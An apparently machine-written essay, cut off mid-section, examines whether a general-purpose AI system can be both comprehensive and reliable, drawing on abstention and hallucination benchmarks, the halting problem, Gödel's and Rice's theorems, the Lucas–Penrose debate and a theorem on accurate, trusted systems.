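# Whether a general-purpose AI system can be both comprehensive and reliable

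## What it means for an AI system to be comprehensive and to be reliable

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a general-purpose AI system as a computer system that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. The best-known examples are chatbots such as ChatGPT, which people use to look up facts, write computer code, draft documents and work through mathematics. These chatbots run on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations, and these often sound as confident as true ones.

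Many people would like an AI system that can take on any intellectual task and give answers they can trust. A long-standing argument holds that no system can do both, because one that takes on every task must either leave some problems unanswered or answer some of them wrongly. Some versions of the argument rest on theorems about what any computer can do, and others on the limits of learning from examples or the way developers score their models.

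The idea is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, Turing (1947) described to the London Mathematical Society a computer then being designed at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, and asked whether a machine could be intelligent. Jack Copeland, who edited the text, knows of no earlier public lecture that mentioned computer intelligence. Turing considered an objection based on the fact that, for certain logical systems, no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable and unprovable, so a machine built for that job must sometimes give no answer. According to the objection, a human mathematician would look for new methods of proof and ought to reach a decision eventually. Turing replied that the machine could be made to give occasional wrong answers instead of none, and that mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new techniques.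 He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He added that several theorems establish almost exactly this, but that they set no limit on the intelligence of a machine that may make mistakes.

### Right, wrong and no answer

In his reply, Turing treats silence and error as different failures. Abstention is declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". Coverage is the share of questions in a stated set that a system answers, and a system is comprehensive if it answers all of them. It is reliable if it is rarely or never wrong when it answers.

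Other writers use "reliable" more broadly. Bengio and colleagues mean the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intended. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes whether a system behaves the same way twice and how much damage its failures do. The narrower sense suits the claim better because it doesn't count abstentions as errors. It also makes reliability alone very easy to achieve. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) remarks that an AI that always says "I don't know" is entirely reliable and not particularly useful. A reliability figure is therefore of little use without a coverage figure.

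Suppose two systems face the same 1,000 questions. System A answers all of them and gets 700 right. System B answers 600, getting 570 right, and declines the other 400.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 700 | 570 |
| Wrong | 300 | 30 |
| Declined | 0 | 400 |
| Coverage | 100% | 60% |
| Accuracy (right answers out of all questions) | 70% | 57% |
| Error among answers given | 30% | 5% |

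A, with 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones, ranks first on a scoreboard that reports only accuracy. Someone who has to act on the answers without checking them would probably prefer B, with 570 right and 30 wrong. If B is simply A with a rule for declining, the rule has withheld 400 of A's answers, of which 130 were right and 270 wrong. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer scores one point, an abstention scores zero and a wrong answer loses *L* points, A scores 700 − 300*L* and B scores 570 − 30*L*. B scores higher when *L* exceeds 130/270, or about 0.48. A stricter or looser rule would give a different pair of coverage and error, and a plot of all such pairs is called a risk–coverage curve.

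Real tests show the same pattern. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, criticise most popular benchmarks for a "false right–wrong dichotomy", in which an honest "I don't know" earns no more than a falsehood. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 24% of the questions, wrong on 75% and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and declined to answer 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate but made nearly three times as many errors. Even the newer model, though, was wrong on 54% of the questions it actually answered. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a hallucination benchmark, two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, were each right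 on 38.8% of questions, but Llama was wrong on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%.

A system can answer a larger share of questions without a higher error rate if it gets better at choosing which ones to decline. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) replaced a filter based on a language model's own confidence with a separate component trained to select which answers to release. On a set of trivia questions, coverage rose from 20.2% to 30.9% and error among the answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%, though the system still left more than two thirds of the questions unanswered.

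Measured coverage also depends on what counts as declining to answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instructs its grader to count any attempt, even a random guess, as an answer and to ignore the hedges around it. "Possibly 1912, but I'm guessing" is therefore graded as right or wrong, not as an abstention. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses a language model to grade each reply by its content. A second model agreed with it about which replies were abstentions in 97.5% of cases, and a simple fixed rule agreed in 93.8%. A difference of a point or two in coverage between systems may therefore come from the grader.

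### Which tasks, and how few errors

"All intellectual tasks" can mean every well-posed problem, every problem that some human can solve, or the tasks that people bring in practice. "Reliable" can mean never wrong, or wrong at most at a stated rate. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that claims of general intelligence are undefined until someone specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, what counts as success and what resources the system may use. The claim that no system can be both comprehensive and reliable needs to be specified in the same way, because whether it is true depends on what its terms mean.

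If a comprehensive system must handle every well-posed problem, it cannot also be right every time. Those problems include all questions of the form "Will this program ever stop?", and no single program answers every one of them correctly (the halting problem). The system's error rate is also undefined until someone specifies how to draw the questions, since there are infinitely many. Majumdar concludes that the idea of a universal problem solver is either mathematically impossible or conceptually empty, because once someone restricts the tasks enough to make success possible, the restriction accounts for all of the success. The claim that the idea is empty seems too strong. "Every question that users asked last year" is a restricted set, and a system that answered all of it correctly would be remarkable.

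Requiring a comprehensive system to solve every problem that some human can solve sounds more modest, but that set of problems is hard to define. Majumdar points out that people differ in education, culture and access to tools, so there is no standard human to compare with. Hardly anyone can multiply two 100-digit numbers in their head, but almost any patient adult can do it on paper. People also disagree about whether humans can solve any problem that no program can. If they cannot, the halting problem alone does not show that a machine must fall short of them.

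In practice, people ask some questions that a system lacks the information to answer, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public. A system that must name a date has about one chance in 365 of being right. OpenAI cites such missing information, along with ambiguous questions, as a reason accuracy in real use stays below 100%. If 2% of users' questions are like this one, a system that answers everything will get nearly 2% of its answers wrong even if it gets all the others right. It therefore cannot be both comprehensive and error-free, though it could be comprehensive and wrong at most 5% of the time. If it may decline to answer, these questions need not cause any errors.

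A single counterexample refutes the claim that a system is never wrong. Engineers in dangerous industries mostly work to a stated error rate instead. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that no combination of methods yet gives general-purpose AI the reliability that critical domains require.

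A system's error rate depends on the mix of questions it is asked. A system could be wrong on 1% of medical questions overall, with all of its errors concerning drug doses for premature babies, a subject that makes up 1% of the mix. A neonatal nurse who asks only about these doses would get a wrong answer every time. A low average error rate is therefore useful evidence about typical use, but the system may still be unreliable in the worst case. Majumdar derives a related result, in which an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can mean that a system no longer qualifies as general.

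### Three meanings of consistency

Several of the arguments turn on whether a system is "consistent", and the word covers three different properties.

A system is logically consistent if it never asserts both a statement and its denial. A system that is never wrong is consistent, since a statement and its denial cannot both be true. But a consistent system can still be wrong. For example, a chatbot that maintains in every conversation that Sydney is the capital of Australia is consistent on that point.

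Rewording consistency means giving correct answers to every equivalent phrasing of the same problem. Bastounis and colleagues call this consistent reasoning. In one of their examples, John is 178 cm tall and Lisa is 179 cm, and two differently worded paragraphs ask who is taller; a person will say "Lisa" both times. Matching answers do not meet their definition if they are wrong. Rabanser and colleagues test a weaker property. They divide an agent's success rate on reworded instructions ("end my plan" for "cancel my subscription") by its success rate on the originals, so an agent that often fails on both can still score well.

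Run-to-run consistency means getting the same result when someone repeats a task under the same conditions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also covers whether the system takes a similar path to the result each time. Neither kind of consistency implies success. On the measure that Rabanser and colleagues use for outcomes, an agent that always fails a task gets the same full score as one that always succeeds. Variation can still reveal errors. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it gave three different titles, all wrong. If a question has only one right answer, at least two of three different replies must be wrong, but three identical replies could be all right or all wrong.

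### Calibration

A system is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The system may state its confidence explicitly ("I am 80% sure"), or the confidence may be the probabilities that a language model assigns to different possible texts. Kalai and colleagues use the second kind in their theory of how hallucinations arise.

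A calibrated system can still be wrong very often, and its confidence levels may not help users decide which answers to discard. System A, which got 700 of 1,000 answers right, would be calibrated if it attached 70% confidence to every answer. It would also be calibrated if it attached 95% confidence to 600 answers, of which 570 were right, and 32.5% to the other 400, of which 130 were right. Only the second set of confidence levels would let a user discard the weaker answers and end up with System B. Rabanser and colleagues call this ability to tell right answers from wrong ones discrimination, and measure it separately from calibration.

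### Programs and formal systems

Proofs about what no AI system can do usually treat the system as a program, a finite list of exact instructions that a machine carries out step by step. In the 1947 lecture, Turing recalled his earlier work on an idealised machine with a central mechanism and an infinite tape for memory. He had concluded that such a machine can carry out any "rule of thumb" process, meaning any fixed procedure a person could follow. Real computers have finite memory, so they can't do any task that the idealised machine can't do, however large or fast they become. A language model is a program in this sense, together with the billions of numbers it has learned.

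A program is a finite text, so a program can take another program's text, or even its own, as input. A program may also run forever without answering. This differs from replying "I don't know" because the user never learns whether an answer is coming. However, a user who sets a time limit can treat no answer by then as an abstention.

A formal system consists of axioms in an exact language and rules for deriving further statements from them. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) recounts that mathematicians since Euclid have tried to write down axioms that imply all the truths of a subject, and that some versions of set theory aim to cover all of mathematics. A proof is a finite sequence of statements, and a program can check whether each step obeys the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* defines a formal system as complete if, for every statement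 in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation, and as consistent if it never proves both. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including the false ones, so it is complete but useless.

A program can use any formal system to answer questions. It generates every possible proof in turn, starting with the shortest, and stops when it finds a proof of the given statement or of its negation. If the system is complete, the search always ends. By Gödel's theorem, no consistent system with a checkable list of axioms and a modest amount of arithmetic is complete, so the program will search forever on some statements.

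## Why no program can settle every problem, and whether people can

A program that searches through the proofs of a formal system will run forever on some statements. No tool that reads the search program and a statement can predict, for every statement, whether the search will end. The reason concerns programs in general rather than proofs.

### The halting problem

A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if some algorithm answers every one of them in a finite number of steps (Wood, 2015). Questions about whether a given whole number is even form a decidable class. The halting problem, the class of questions about whether a given program will ever stop when run on a given input, is undecidable.

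Gao, in *Decidability and Undecidability*, proves this for programs that receive their own text as input. In plain words, the proof goes like this:

1. Suppose there is a program C that reads the text of any program and always answers correctly whether that program stops when it receives its own text.
2. Use C to write a new program, G. When G receives a program's text, it runs C on that text. If C answers "runs forever", G stops. If C answers "stops", G goes into an endless loop.
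3. Give G its own text. If C answers "stops", G loops forever. If C answers "runs forever", G stops. C is wrong either way.
4. So C cannot exist.

Logicians call this a diagonal argument, a proof that uses a system to construct a case the system gets wrong whatever answer it gives. Lecture notes from the University of Basel extend the result to all programs and all inputs. A program that could handle every combination of program and input could also handle any program given its own text as input, which no program can do. Turing used the result to show that no machine can sort every formula of basic logic into provable and unprovable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity*.

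The difficulty lies entirely with programs that run forever. Anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does. But running a program for a year without it stopping doesn't show that it will run forever, because it might stop a minute later.

The proof assumes that C always gives an answer. A real AI system A might instead reply "I don't know" or never reply at all. To cover these cases, we can write G so that it stops if A answers "runs forever" and otherwise never stops. We then ask A whether G stops when given its own text.

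| What A does | What G does | Result for A |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "stops" | Runs forever | Wrong |
| Answers "runs forever" | Stops | Wrong |
| Answers "I don't know" | Runs forever | Abstained |
| Never answers | Runs forever | No answer |

Any program that is given every halting question must therefore answer at least one incorrectly or leave at least one unanswered, either by abstaining or by running forever.

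Every program fails on infinitely many halting questions. If a program failed on only finitely many, a developer could store the right answers in a table and have the program look them up. The repaired program would then answer every halting question correctly, so it would be the impossible C.

Randomness doesn't help either. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so they may give different answers to the same question. Suppose a randomised program gave the right answer to every halting question with a probability above one half. An ordinary program could work through the possible sequences of random choices, adding up the probability of each answer until one total passed one half, and then output that answer. That program would always be right, which is impossible. So for every randomised program, there are some halting questions that it has at best an even chance of answering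 correctly.

### Gödel's theorems and Rice's theorem

Formal systems have the same limit. The language of arithmetic can express the statement that a particular program never stops on a particular input. If a formal system settled every statement of this kind and proved only true ones, a program could answer all halting questions by searching for proofs. No program can do this, so a formal system that proves only true statements of this kind must leave some of them unsettled.

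Gödel reached two theorems about this limit by a different route. He had them by November 1930, several years before Turing's work on halting, and published them in January 1931. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the conditions under which they hold.

- Gödel's first theorem: let F be a consistent formal system whose axioms a program can recognise, and let F contain Robinson arithmetic, which consists of seven axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication. Then some sentence in F's language is one that F can neither prove nor disprove. Gödel's own proof assumed slightly more than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936.
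- Gödel's second theorem: if F is consistent and contains a little more arithmetic, usually including a limited form of proof by induction, then F cannot prove the arithmetical sentence that expresses F's own consistency.

To prove the first theorem, Gödel assigned a number to every formula and every proof, so that statements about proofs became statements about numbers. He then constructed a sentence, now called the Gödel sentence of F, and F proves that this sentence holds if and only if no number codes a proof of it in F. If F proved the sentence, it would also prove that such a proof exists, because F can verify any finite calculation. By the equivalence, F would then prove the sentence's negation as well, and so be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it has no proof of its Gödel sentence, and the sentence is therefore true.

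The second theorem follows because this reasoning can be formalized in F. F proves "if F is consistent, then the Gödel sentence holds". If F could also prove its own consistency, it would prove the Gödel sentence, which a consistent F cannot do.

The first theorem concerns what one particular system can prove. It is often taken to mean that some truths are beyond proof altogether, which the Stanford Encyclopedia calls a misunderstanding. Anyone can add the unprovable sentence as a new axiom, although the enlarged system then has an unprovable Gödel sentence of its own. Mathematicians also move to stronger systems for ordinary reasons. In 1944 Reuben Goodstein used methods stronger than the standard axioms of arithmetic to prove that certain sequences of whole numbers always end at zero. Kirby and Paris showed in 1982 that those axioms are too weak to prove this.

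Some useful subjects fall outside the theorems' conditions. Alfred Tarski showed in 1948 that a program can decide every statement of elementary Euclidean geometry, and every statement about adding and multiplying real numbers, as long as the statements are about individual points or numbers, not arbitrary sets of them. A single program can cover all of those subjects and never be wrong, given enough time.

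Rice's theorem extends the halting result to questions about what programs do. According to UC Davis lecture notes, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has a given property, if the property meets two conditions. First, the property must depend only on which inputs a program accepts, so two programs that accept the same inputs either both have it or both lack it. Second, at least one program must have the property and at least one must lack it.

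The proof shows that anyone who could test for such a property could also solve the halting problem. *Rice's theorem and the halting problem* starts with a program S that has the property, and assumes that a program that never stops on any input lacks it. To find out whether a program M stops on input x, one can test a new program that first runs M on x and then behaves exactly like S. If M stops, the new program behaves like S and so has the property. If M runs forever, the new program never stops on any input and so lacks it.

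Questions about how a program is written, or what it does within a fixed time, need not meet these conditions. Notes from Swarthmore College give "accepts some input within 100 steps" as an example the theorem does not cover. A checker can settle that question by trying inputs, because a program can read only a limited amount of text in 100 steps.

This exception weakens one of Majumdar's conclusions. Majumdar defines general intelligence for agents with a fixed budget of computing time and memory, and uses Rice's theorem to argue that no program can correctly certify which agents qualify. But if the list of tasks is finite and every agent must finish within a fixed number of steps, a certifier can run each agent on each task. Majumdar's conclusion holds only if the family of tasks is infinite or an agent has no fixed limit on its steps.

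*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys theorems of this kind and sorts them by mechanism. The halting, Gödel and Rice results are limits on deduction. Other theorems concern induction, where finite data fits many explanations, or indistinguishability, where even unlimited data would not be enough to tell two explanations apart. The remaining categories are trade-offs between goals that no one can fully achieve together, and intractable problems, whose solutions exist but take too much time or memory to find.

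Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that limits on deduction rule out 100% guarantees of safety, while probabilistic guarantees remain attainable. The theorems alone do not rule out every 100% guarantee. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that certifies every program, but a person can still prove that a particular program, such as one that prints 0 and stops, behaves as it should. Brcic and Yampolskiy also argue that nobody knows the axioms of the physical world. This applies even to a program proved correct, because it has to run on a physical machine and deal with real events.

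### The argument against general AI

These theorems supply the main step in a short argument:

1. A general AI system must take on every well-posed problem.
2. An AI system is a program.
3. For some classes of problems, no program answers every case correctly.
4. So a general AI system must leave some problems unanswered or answer some of them wrongly.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the halting proof establishes that undecidable classes exist. The claim that AI systems are programs is also fairly secure, because Turing's idealised machine can do anything a real computer can.

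One objection is that a real computer has finite memory and so can be in only finitely many states. If it returns to an earlier state without new input, it is in a loop, and a larger computer could in principle detect this. But a memory of just 300 bits has about 10^90 possible states, far too many to track. Another objection is that developers keep updating their systems. An updated system may well answer the question that the earlier version could not, but it is still a program, so someone can construct a new G from it.

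An AI system might also consult people. Whether that would take it past the limit depends on whether people can do something that no program can.

The weakest premise is that a general system must attempt every well-posed problem. Majumdar thinks universal problem solving is impossible if the tasks are unrestricted. No amount of training data would change that. If the tasks are restricted, Majumdar considers the idea empty, because the restriction would explain the success. Redefining "solve" to avoid the impossibility would, in Majumdar's view, make the word meaningless.

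The case against unrestricted tasks is sound. The case against restricted ones is weaker, because a restriction can make a class of problems decidable without making it easy. An example is deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most a million characters from the standard axioms of set theory, which are more than enough for ordinary mathematics. The class is decidable, since a program can check every text up to that length. But with an alphabet of 100 symbols there are about 10^2,000,000 such texts, too many for any computer to check. A system that usually found the proofs would succeed because of its own methods, not because of the million-character limit.

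A system that answered 99% of a stated set of questions correctly and said "I don't know" to the rest would still be solving problems in the ordinary sense of the word. Majumdar's own definition of general intelligence allows for failures. It requires an agent to reach a set standard on all but a stated fraction of the tasks drawn from a stated mix, and the halting theorem does not rule that out.

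### Open problems and undecidable problems

According to notes from Harvey Mudd College, "decidable" and "solvable", in their technical sense, describe families of tasks that one algorithm handles in a uniform way. An undecidable problem is therefore different from one that nobody has solved yet. A single yes-or-no question is always decidable, because either the program "print yes" or the program "print no" is correct, even if nobody knows which.

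Diophantine equations show the difference between solving every problem of a kind and solving particular ones. These equations combine whole numbers and unknowns by addition and multiplication, and their solutions must be whole numbers. The equation x² + y² = 2 has four solutions (x and y can each be 1 or −1), and x² + y² = 3 has none. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that no program can decide for every such equation whether a solution exists. Individual equations can still be easy, or hard but solvable. For decades nobody knew whether x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 had a solution, until Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found one by computer in 2019.

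Logicians also call a single statement undecidable when a particular set of axioms neither proves nor disproves it. The continuum hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets, is undecidable in this sense under the standard axioms of set theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, there is no indication whether it is true, false or perhaps neither. If an AI system is asked whether the hypothesis is true, the best available answer is that the standard axioms do not settle it.

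Undecidability puts no general limit on the share of questions a program can answer. Suppose 1% of a stream of questions are halting questions and the rest are sums. The whole class is undecidable, but a program that does the sums and abstains on everything else answers 99% of the questions and makes no mistakes. It can also answer some of the halting questions by running the program each one is about for an hour and reporting those that stop. Whether most cases in an undecidable class are solvable depends on the class and on how often each question comes up.

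For any finite set of questions with right answers, some program answers them all correctly, because a program can store a table of the answers. People will only ever ask an AI system finitely many yes-or-no questions, so such a program exists for all of those that have right answers. The halting theorem therefore does not imply that a system must fail on some question a person will actually ask. But it does rule out a general method for filling in such tables, so developers have no guarantee of finding the right entries.

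### Whether people escape the limit

The argument against general AI would carry more weight if people could solve problems that no program can. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that they can, and declared that Gödel's theorem "proves that Mechanism is false", meaning that minds are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose defended similar claims in books published in 1989 and 1994. MIT's *First Incompleteness Theorem*, a set of lecture notes, applies the reasoning to every arithmetical sentence that people can recognise as true by any method, including methods other than formal proof. The argument has five steps:

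1. Suppose that the human mathematical mind is equivalent to a program. Then a formal system F proves exactly the sentences that people can recognise as true.
2. F is consistent, because people recognise only truths.
3. By Gödel's first theorem, the Gödel sentence of F is true, but F cannot prove it.
4. People can follow this reasoning, so they recognise that the Gödel sentence is true.
5. People therefore recognise a truth that F cannot prove, which contradicts the supposition. So the human mind is not equivalent to any program.

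Turing had already answered an argument of this kind in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He accepted that every machine has questions it cannot answer correctly, but pointed out that nobody had proved the human intellect free of the same limitation. As in his 1947 lecture, he noted that people make mistakes too, so they have little reason to feel superior when a machine gives a wrong answer. He added that a person who finds a question one machine gets wrong has not outdone all machines at once, since a different machine might answer it correctly.

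The argument assumes that people accept only truths. If they sometimes accept falsehoods, F may be inconsistent, and Gödel's theorem does not apply to inconsistent systems. A defender can reply that the argument concerns an ideal mathematician who corrects every mistake, but then it is no longer about the people we would compare with an AI system. Actual people will only ever settle a finite number of yes-or-no questions, and for any finite list of answers there is a program that reproduces it.

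The fourth step has a gap even for an ideal mathematician. Gödel's proof shows people only that if F is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. F can prove that conditional too. To go further than F, people would have to know that F is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia traces this objection to Putnam in 1960 and reports a wide consensus that arguments like Lucas's fail, although Lucas and Penrose have both replied to their critics.

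Experts do not always know whether a system is consistent. In 1932 the logician Alonzo Church suggested in a letter to Gödel that the incompleteness results would not apply to a system of his own. Stephen Kleene and Rosser later proved that Church's system was inconsistent.

Reasoners find it especially hard to establish that their own methods are sound, meaning that whatever they prove is true. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that a formal system meeting the conditions of Gödel's second theorem can prove "if this sentence is provable in the system, it is true" only for sentences it can already prove. Such a system therefore cannot prove its own soundness unless it is inconsistent and proves everything. If people's mathematical reasoning is equivalent to such a system, they cannot prove its soundness either. They may believe that their reasoning is sound, and may be right,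 but the Lucas–Penrose argument requires them to know it. A more recent argument by the computer scientists Rina Panigrahy and Vatsal Sharan does not require this self-knowledge because it starts from a system that its users trust never to err.

Paul Benacerraf concluded more cautiously in 1967 that people may be equivalent to some program without being able to find out which one. In that case nobody could write down that program's Gödel sentence, let alone recognise it as true.

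Gödel claimed less than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture he concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are Diophantine problems that people can never solve by any means. He favoured the first possibility, because he thought human reason would be irrational if it asked questions it could never answer. But he acknowledged that his theorems do not rule out the second. If some problems are beyond people too, a machine could solve everything people can and still leave halting questions unanswered.

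### The argument from complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith also hold that machines will never have general intelligence, but their argument does not rely on undecidable problems. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they restate the case they made in an earlier book. They argue that computers run algorithms, that algorithms implement mathematical models, and that mathematics can model complex systems only partially and for limited purposes. Because they see human intelligence as the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings, they conclude that no computer program can reproduce what human intelligence does.

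The technical part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over all possible states, weighted by their probability. Landgrebe and Smith take an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, but a player who starts with $100 and wins once and loses once is left with $90. After 100 rounds, a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 52 cents, while the average over all possible outcomes is about $13,000 because a few very lucky players hold enormous sums.

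Machine learning usually relies on training data that resembles the cases a system will meet in use. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour is non-ergodic, so new situations will always differ from past ones, and a low error rate on past data does not guarantee a low error rate in future. They apply the same reasoning to the theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs. The theorem assumes a fixed function, whereas people's circumstances keep changing. It also does not show that training will find the right network.

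They also consider the reply that brains are physical and that computers can simulate physical systems. They argue that nobody can obtain the equations and starting state of a brain, which they estimate has roughly 10^26 interacting particles. They do not claim that a complex system's behaviour would be uncomputable if someone knew both.

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) replied to the first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book. He argues that they show at most that today's mathematics cannot model the brain completely. To show that no future method could do so, they would need a proof like the one for the halting problem, and they do not offer one. He remarks that prehistoric hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus, but their descendants invented it. The 2026 restatement does not supply the proof. In it, Landgrebe and Smith say that they do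 not think the human mind can create the necessary mathematics, which is a prediction about future research.

Rapaport also doubts that general intelligence requires a complete model of a brain. He writes that AI researchers mostly want a system that performs within the range of human ability, by whatever method. People act on partial and sometimes mistaken models of the world, and a complete model would be too complicated to use. Landgrebe and Smith agree that people respond well to new situations without preparation, and regard this ability as the essence of intelligence. But they do not show that a machine would need a full mathematical model of the world, or of a brain, to do something similar. A system may also succeed in new situations without a guarantee that it will.

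Landgrebe and Smith discount high test scores as evidence against their view. They cite an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. The audit examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found signs that several developers' models had seen some of the solutions in training. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that faulty tests do not show that machines lack the ability, but they predict that on fresh tests machines will be unable to cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material" (tokens are the pieces of text that a language model processes).

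Results in mathematics count against that prediction. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaProof produced computer-checked solutions to three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, two in algebra and one in number theory. The problems were new, so the system could not have copied the solutions from its training material. But mathematics has fixed rules, and a computer can check each step of a formal proof. Landgrebe and Smith's main claim is about conversation and action in changing surroundings, where there is often no such check, so success at mathematics is weak evidence about that claim.

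Rapaport disagrees with Landgrebe and Smith partly about how reliable a machine needs to be. In a passage on self-driving cars that he quotes from their book, Landgrebe and Smith ask for the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, and say that it is unattainable where complex systems are involved. Rapaport replies that human drivers don't meet that standard either. He would compare how many serious accidents the cars and human drivers have in total, even if some of the cars' accidents were kinds that people rarely cause.

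## Why a system trusted never to err misses problems its users can solve

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2026) consider an AI system that its users assume is never wrong. They prove that if the assumption is true, the system cannot solve some problems that its users can solve easily. The halting theorem alone does not show this, because it leaves open whether people can solve any of the problems that a given program misses.

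### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

The theorem rests on four definitions.

- AI system: a system that takes an instance of a task and either solves it or abstains, for example by answering "don't know". It may make random choices, and it does not have to prove its answers.
- Accuracy: on every instance, the system either answers correctly or abstains. If it makes random choices, every answer it has any chance of giving must be correct.
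- Trust: a group of people trusts a system if every person in the group assumes that the system is accurate.
- Human-level reasoning: for every instance to which a human has a provably correct solution, the system has a non-zero chance of solving it too.

The main theorem is that a system can have at most two of three properties: accuracy, the trust of a group of people, and human-level reasoning. A system that is accurate and trusted by such a group therefore does not have human-level reasoning.

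"Accuracy" here means that the system is never wrong when it answers, which is the strictest form of reliability. It does not mean the share of all questions the system gets right. Human-level reasoning amounts to covering every problem that people can solve with proof. A one-in-a-billion chance of solving each of these problems is enough, but a system that can never solve one of them does not qualify.

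Trust is people's assumption that a system is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that a system may be accurate even if no available test or proof can establish it, and that people may trust an inaccurate system because their tests missed its errors. The theorem applies whether trust comes from proofs, testing or both.

### The program that the system cannot certify

The first task is to decide whether a program is well-behaved, meaning that it stops on every input. A system, called A, can answer "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know".

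The idea is easiest to see if A always replies and makes no random choices. As in the halting proof, someone writes a program D that runs A on D's own text. D loops forever if A answers "well-behaved", and otherwise stops at once. An accurate A therefore never answers "well-behaved", so D stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can conclude that D is well-behaved, but A cannot give that answer.

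This version fails if A itself might run forever, because D would then run forever too. The full proof avoids the difficulty by using traces. A trace is a complete record of the steps A takes on a particular input, up to its answer. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program, which they call the Gödel program, that receives the text of a program P and a supposed trace T. It works as follows:

1. Check whether T is a valid trace of A examining P. If it isn't, return 0.
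2. If T is valid but ends in any answer other than "well-behaved", return 0.
3. If T ends in "well-behaved", and P accepts inputs of this kind, run P on the pair (P, T). Return the word "Not" followed by whatever P returns.

If A is accurate, the Gödel program always stops. Checking a finite record takes finitely many steps, so the program could run forever only in step 3, where it runs P. But it runs P only when A has certified that P stops on every input, and since A is accurate, P stops.

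Suppose A certified the Gödel program itself. Someone could then give the Gödel program its own text together with the trace of A certifying it. In step 3 the program would have to return "Not" followed by its own output on the same input. No finite text equals itself with "Not" in front, so the program would keep calling itself and never return anything. It would not be well-behaved, and A's answer would be false. An accurate A therefore never certifies the Gödel program.

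An accurate A has no chance of giving the right answer, even if it makes random choices. If it had any chance of certifying the program, some trace would record A doing so, and that one trace is enough for the contradiction.

Trust enters the argument only when people use A's accuracy as a premise.

| | People trust A | People do not trust A |
|---|---|---|
| A is accurate | The Gödel program always stops. People can prove it from their assumption, and A cannot certify it. | The Gödel program always stops and A cannot certify it, but people lack the premise for this proof. |
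| A is sometimes wrong | People draw the same conclusion, which may be false. | The argument gives no conclusion. |

### Planning, graph search and other properties

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning. A planning problem gives a start state, a goal state and a program that computes the result of each move, and the task is to find a sequence of moves that reaches the goal or prove that none exists. They turn a halting question into a planning problem by treating each stage of a program's run as a state, each step as a move, and stopping as the goal. An accurate, trusted system that makes no random choices will then fail on some planning problem, even though a short proof shows that the problem has no plan. If the system also always finishes, it cannot determine that a plan exists for some other problem that provably has one.

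The planner in these problems never has to choose between moves, because a program without random choices has only one possible next step at each stage. The theorem is correct about planning in general, but it gives little reason to expect failures in scheduling deliveries or routing a robot.

The graph version concerns time. The task is to decide whether a path leads from one point to another in a graph, which is a set of points with links between them. A short program describes the graph by listing each point's links. The graph is finite, so a system could always find the answer by exploring it. The proof uses a program that runs A to predict whether the program itself will stop within T steps. If A outputs "no", the program stops immediately, and otherwise it loops forever.

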